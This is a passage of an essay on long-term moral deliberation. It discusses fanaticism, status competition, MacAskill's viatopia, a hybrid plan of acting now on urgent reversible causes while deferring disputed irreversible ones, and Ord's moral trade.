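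*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that 500 million to a billion people, or 6 to 12 per cent of humanity, could count as fanatics. It defines them by dogmatic certainty, hatred of outsiders and willingness to use violence. The estimate is rough and relies on surveys, which can mislead. One result seemed to show that a quarter of people in China believed at least 58 per cent of humanity deserved eternal, unbearable pain. Dai suspected that the results were mixed up or that many respondents had answered at random.

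Time alone might not reduce the proportion of fanatics. Suppose that in each generation 9 per cent of fanatics give up their ideology or fail to pass it on, while 1 per cent of everyone else takes one up. The share of fanatics then settles at 10 per cent, whatever it was at the start, and stays there for as long as the debate lasts. It would halve if fanatics became about twice as likely to leave, or others about half as likely to join. Reflection might bring about either change, and the same essay notes that many fanatics are capable of reform and that many followers are ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty.

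The essay gives several reasons to expect fanatics to lose in the long run. They reject useful evidence, quarrel with possible allies and drive away talented people, as Nazi Germany did with many of its best physicists. But most of these weaknesses matter because open societies compete with fanatical ones and win. A pause that limited competition between countries would protect fanatics from some of the consequences of their mistakes. This is a better example of Larks's worry than most of his own. Migration to freer societies could still weaken fanatical ones if people were allowed to leave.

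Keeping fanatics out of the deliberation would require someone to decide who they were. A campaigner who is certain that nothing can outweigh torture might look fanatical to her opponents. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* distinguishes fanaticism from strong conviction. It gives Martin Luther King Jr. as an example of conviction because he stayed open to evidence, worked with people of other races and opposed violence. This suggests judging people by how they treat opponents rather than by how sure they are. That rule would let the campaigner speak, but it would also admit a fanatic who waited until the final vote to use force.

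### Arguing for status

Althaus fears a minority of people, but Dai's concern applies to nearly everyone. He thinks morality is "in large part a status game", in which people adopt and display moral views partly to win respect. He adds that people rarely discuss this because anyone who admits to holding a view for status loses status.

A long reflection might make the problem worse. If nobody is poor and debating values is everyone's main occupation, moral opinions could become a major way to stand out. Althaus agrees that competition for status could become more common as scarcity declines. It is hard to say which views would benefit. Suffering-focused views could spread in a group that admires compassion, as members compete to show concern for ever smaller animals, such as shrimps and springtails, whether or not those animals feel anything. A group that admires ambition might instead compete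 to plan the largest possible civilisation. A secret ballot would let people vote against the fashionable view, but by then they might have heard only fashionable arguments all their lives.

Competition for status isn't always harmful. Mathematicians compete fiercely for prestige, but they win it with proofs that their rivals can check. Moral arguments are much harder to check, and Dai points out that people disagree strongly about which ones are better. Philosophers who have read the same books on a problem often reach opposite conclusions.

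He also notes that the number of arguments and replies grows exponentially. If every argument prompts three replies, and each of those prompts three more, the twenty-first round alone would contain more than ten billion replies, at least one for every participant. Nobody could read them all, so someone would have to choose which lines of argument to pursue. Whoever chose would have great influence over the result, even without winning an argument.

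Dai doubts that most people have the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. If he is right, giving everyone an equal say could produce poor conclusions, but letting trained philosophers select the arguments would give the articulate class the power that Posner feared. People might instead ask AI systems to select the arguments. Dai thinks AI may improve more slowly at philosophy than at mathematics or programming, because philosophers can't quickly and easily tell it whether an answer is right. He also warns that AI systems could give very different answers to different people, in which case ten billion participants might not be having the same debate.

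## Viatopia and plans that relieve suffering now and defer the rest

MacAskill's latest proposal, viatopia, depends less on a single debate among ten billion people, who may never hold one, let alone agree at the end of it. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), MacAskill describes a viatopia as a waystation from which people could reach an excellent future. The name means "by way of this place". Viatopia keeps options open, but it doesn't by itself free hens from cages. A hybrid plan would relieve the worst suffering now and defer only the choices that are irreversible and still disputed.

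### A waystation instead of a destination

MacAskill compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness. They could guess which path leads to their destination, deal with their most pressing problem (such as low supplies), or climb to higher ground to see where they are.

Guessing the path is like utopian planning, in which people design an ideal society and try to build it. MacAskill rejects utopian planning because past utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, look dystopian to us now, and ours would probably look abhorrent to our descendants. However, Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, defends a pragmatic utopianism based on humility and hope, and argues that averting disaster is not enough without some vision of what people want.

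Dealing with the supplies is like solving society's most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill likes much about this approach, but he thinks it gives no way to rank huge problems that arise together. If AI could soon cure most diseases but might also entrench a tyranny, someone who tackles the most obvious problem first may rush to develop the cures. MacAskill would accept later cures to avoid being locked into a terrible future.

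Viatopia is William MacAskill's term for a state from which society is well placed to reach a very good future. He thinks some goods would help any society, whatever its members were aiming for. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also wants people to be able to reflect on their values, and institutions stable enough that nobody could easily overturn them.

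The long reflection is now only one version of viatopia. Superintelligent AI could do so much thinking that the reflection might not take long, so MacAskill thinks it unwise to build a long wait into the goal. Another version is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own ideals, anyone may leave, and no community may impose its ideal on the rest. People with urgent moral views could lose much less under a short reflection or separate communities than under a 10,000-year pause.

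MacAskill also defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If that outcome scores 100, a society with a 60 per cent chance of reaching it and a 40 per cent chance of a future worth 0 has an expected value of 60, so it qualifies. If the worse future were worth −100 instead, the expected value would be 20 and the society would not qualify.

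This definition fits the total view better than a strict suffering-focused view. If a universe without suffering scores zero and every other outcome is negative, the best feasible outcome might score −5. Half of that is −2.5, which is better than the best feasible outcome, so no society could qualify. MacAskill allows for small changes to suit different moral views. One alternative, which he offers for views that reject such numerical scores, would solve the problem by requiring a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one.

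Some readers doubt that the idea is useful, including David Mathers, who asks in a comment on the essay why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill would presumably answer with his example of a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will help. The analogy is convincing for peace and health, which people have wanted for thousands of years, but less so for designing a system in which better arguments win.

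Mathers also noticed that the essay doesn't mention the concentration of power. MacAskill discussed it at length in a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He wants power to be widely distributed because any single ruler probably has the wrong moral view and would hear too little disagreement to correct it. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether viatopia was a slightly vacuous notion. MacAskill replied that he intended it as a framework for organising people's thinking, and that questions such as who should hold power mattered more than his current answers to them.

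He had described the essay as the first in a series, but by June 2026 Forethought's list of his articles showed no second essay with viatopia in its title. In October he again discussed getting on track for the best futures, in Forethought's podcast *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026).

### Sorting choices

A hybrid plan takes a piecemeal approach to some problems and a viatopian approach to the rest. No single published work sets out the sorting rule used here, but others have suggested parts of it. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, proposes speeding up uses of AI in health, education and the production of basic wealth while slowing down dangerous ones, so that people don't do anything irreversible before they have reflected. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider which challenges can wait until superintelligent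 AI can help, and which opportunities will close before then.

Under this rule, people should act now if delay would cause large losses, the act is reversible and most moral views support it. They should wait if the act is irreversible and disputed. Other combinations need more judgement. If an act is reversible but disputed, people could try it on a small scale or vote on it in the usual way. If it is irreversible but almost everyone supports it, they could go ahead if delay would cause large losses.

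| Choice | Cost of delay | Can people undo it? | Support among moral views | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the worst farming practices | High | Yes, at first | Broad | Act now |
| Alter wild ecosystems | Unknown, perhaps very high | Usually not | Disputed | Defer, but study and run enclosed trials |
| Develop life-extending medicine | High for people alive today | Partly | Broad | Act now, unless it requires superintelligence |
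| Settle other stars | Low on the total view | No | Disputed | Defer |

Farming is the clearest case for acting now. A government that bans cages for hens can lift the ban a year later, and the ban is an improvement on every view that gives animals' suffering much weight. Tens of billions of land animals are slaughtered each year, so even a short delay affects a great many.

Wild ecosystems are a much harder case. In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether MacAskill's views could imply that people should spend their time destroying nature. MacAskill said this was possible but very unlikely to be the best thing people could do, because the future is so much larger than the nature that exists today. He also said he was very unsure about the lives of wild animals. Someone that unsure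 has good reason to pay ecologists to study the question rather than let anyone wipe out a predator species.

The plan has to divide medical research by risk. Ordinary researchers can look for drugs against the diseases of old age without risking everyone's life, so they should continue. If a cure for ageing requires superintelligence, the plan would defer the cure along with the AI, perhaps only for a brief pause before deployment.

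### Three views and three policies

Suppose people are considering a century-long pause. They could act on everything now, pause everything, or follow the hybrid plan, taking the urgent actions now and deferring the disputed choices. The next table gives invented values for each part of the decision. Each row has its own scale, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| View | Urgent acts during the century | Disputed choices made now | Disputed choices made after reflection |
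|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 600 | 700 |
| Suffering-focused | 40 | −120 | −60 |
| Person-affecting | 30 | 50 | 10 |

On the total view, the value of a century of relief on one planet is tiny compared with what is at stake in settling the galaxies. On the suffering-focused view, settling space does harm on average, but less if people reflect first. On the person-affecting view, it is better to make the disputed choices now, because most people alive today would die during a pause, and without one they might get medicine that only superintelligence could invent.

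Adding the relevant figures gives the value of each policy.

| View | Act on everything now | Pause everything | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 601 | 700 | 701 |
| Suffering-focused | −80 | −60 | −20 |
| Person-affecting | 80 | 10 | 40 |

The hybrid ranks above a full pause on all three views. Both policies defer the disputed choices in the same way, so the difference in each row is the value of the urgent acts. The result therefore holds whenever the urgent acts do some good on every view and don't make the later choices worse.

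If the urgent acts do make the later choices worse, believers in the total view will be the first to abandon the hybrid. They gain only 1 from the urgent acts, so they would prefer a full pause if those acts reduced the value of the later choices by more than one part in 700. This could easily happen, because if the plan lets people act early on urgent causes, someone will declare that settling space is urgent, and a small chance of their succeeding would be enough to outweigh the relief. Believers in the other two views could accept losses of up to 40 and 30 on their own scales.

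But the urgent acts might also improve the later choices. People who have stopped keeping hens in cages may be less likely to take cages to other planets. If this raised the 700 to 707, the believer in the total view would value the improvement seven times as much as the relief itself. She should therefore judge the hybrid almost entirely by how it affects the deliberation.

The person-affecting view still ranks acting on everything first. With a much shorter deferral, most people alive today would survive to benefit from the disputed choices, and waiting could make the AI safer for them. If these benefits raised the last figure in the row from 10 to more than 50, this view would rank the hybrid first too. For suffering-focused views, the hybrid's main weakness is that it leaves most wild animals as they are, but a full pause does the same, so this doesn't affect how they rank the two.

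### Urgent acts that become hard to undo

A ban on factory farming may not stay reversible, because skills and demand would disappear. Suppose reversing it would cost $1 billion in the first year and 10 per cent more each year after that. After fifty years, reversing it would cost about $117 billion. The planners might have been right to call the ban reversible when they introduced it, but their grandchildren would be unable to reverse it in practice. A hybrid plan could require a review before the cost grew too high, though someone would have to set that limit.

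Life-extending medicine is hard to take back once people depend on it. A government can stop funding the research, but withdrawing a treatment would kill the people who need it to stay alive. The treatment could also keep a dictator healthy for centuries, and death has been one of the few reliable limits on how long dictators rule. Most moral views support longer and healthier lives, but their supporters have reason to want some protection against permanent rulers first.

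Urgent acts can also work against one another. People currently slaughter about eleven land animals per person each year, so if medicine added ten years to someone's life, about 110 more animals might die for food. Someone with a suffering-focused view might therefore support the medicine only after the worst farms had closed. Whether the urgent acts have broad support could thus depend on their order.

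### Who decides what has broad support

Ord (2015) notes in *Moral Trade* that some people believe in an inalienable right to abortion, while others think abortion is the moral equivalent of murder. He describes a similar disagreement about eating meat. The hybrid plan would treat the two disputes very differently.

To someone who thinks abortion is killing, every day of delay means deaths that nobody can undo. By her standards, a ban is as urgent as closing factory farms is to an animal campaigner. It is also as reversible, since a legislature could repeal it later just as it could allow cages again. The plan would leave a ban out only because too many other views oppose it. If the plan included one, people who believe in a right to abortion would object just as strongly, since a woman can't undo having been forced to give birth. Leaving each country's laws alone is no more neutral, because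 it favours whichever side won there before the pause.

Which causes qualify under the rule depends on how one counts support. If one counts moral views, total, suffering-focused and person-affecting views can all condemn the worst farms, which makes the case for closing them look unanimous. If one counts what people buy, support for factory farming is widespread. One could also give suffering-focused views two votes by counting the strict and mild versions separately. A defender could say that the rule still treats everyone alike, since anyone's cause qualifies if enough other views support it. But someone has to choose a counting method before the rule can produce a list, and people who already know what they want on the list will argue about the method.

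MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he admired the American Constitutional Convention of 1787 because about forty people agreed on procedures that left room for debate and later change. But the delegates disagreed about slavery, so they put off part of the question for twenty years by agreeing that Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808. Enslaved people had no say in the delay and were harmed by it. A plan that acts only on causes with broad support would also have put the question off, unless it counted the views of those who were suffering.

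The goods on MacAskill's list have a similar problem. Some environmentalists want less industry and fewer people, and some religious communities think wealth corrupts. A strict suffering-focused campaigner may fear technology because it makes settling space easier. People who don't want these goods can try to live without them, but other people's use of them will still affect them. For example, a factory upstream can ruin the river of a village that refuses tractors. Peace and a low risk of catastrophe are more widely acceptable than abundance and technology, though someone who hopes for human extinction would reject even those.

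### Compensating the people who wait

Supporters of a pause could compensate people whose urgent causes the plan leaves out. One way to do this is what Ord calls moral trade, which is trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it, although neither has changed the other's mind.

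Such trades happen on a small scale. In *Ethics trading*, Kaufman (2015) describes sometimes skipping meat he would otherwise have eaten so that a vegan friend can have some cheese.

Moral trade suits disputes about delay because timing matters much more on some views than on others. On the total view, giving up resources this century loses almost nothing if it improves what happens to the galaxies later. Suppose believers in the total view pay for a large programme of medical research in exchange for support for the hybrid plan. In the example above, this might lower the hybrid's value by 5 on the total view and raise it by 45 on the person-affecting view. The hybrid would then be worth 696 on the total view, still far more than the 601 from acting on everything now, and 85 on the person-affecting view, just above the 80 from acting on everything now.

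MacAskill thinks similar bargains could settle much larger disagreements. People who care mainly about what is near them could look after Earth and its surroundings while total utilitarians settled distant stars, and each group might get 99.99 per cent of what it wanted. He also thinks better ways of making agreements could end factory farming, and perhaps all animal farming, because most people who eat meat don't want animals to suffer. The gains are much smaller when two groups want as much of the universe as possible but disagree about what to fill it with.

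Which side has to make concessions depends on what would happen without a deal. If the world would otherwise act on everything now, supporters of reflection have to offer the others something in return for waiting. If it would otherwise pause everything, animal campaigners have to offer something in return for permission to close the farms. Ord's theory starts from that default and looks for changes that both sides prefer to it, but it doesn't show whether the default was fair. Similarly, Ord notes in a comment on MacAskill's essay that a market economy can be efficient, in the sense that nobody can gain without someone else losing, while one person thrives and eight billion live in misery.

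The two sides also have to trust each other. Victoria can ask Paul whether he is still avoiding meat, or each can deposit money that they lose if they break the agreement. But she will find it much harder to know whether Paul would have given up meat anyway. Ord thinks this problem grows with the length of a deal, which makes it especially serious for a pause lasting a century, because nobody could say in 2100 whether the farms would have closed without the payments.

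Payments can encourage bad behaviour as well. Someone might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Wiblin suggested a worse case, in which someone threatens to open the cruellest possible farm unless people pay him not to. Ord expects people would stop offering such deals if the deals made things worse overall. MacAskill calls extortion his biggest worry about a world that relies on trade between widely distributed powers.

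Some people would refuse to trade at all. Ord suggests that opposing campaigns, such as those for and against abortion rights, could each give up an equal amount in donations and send the money to a charity that both sides support. A woman who thinks abortion is killing might agree to that and still reject any payment for dropping her cause, just as most people would refuse money to ignore a murder.

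Trade also compensates the people who hold a moral view, who are often not the ones who suffer from the delay. An animal campaigner might accept a deal that closes the farms in ten years instead of fifty, but the hens that die in those ten years get nothing from it. People who die waiting for a cure can be compensated only while they are still alive.
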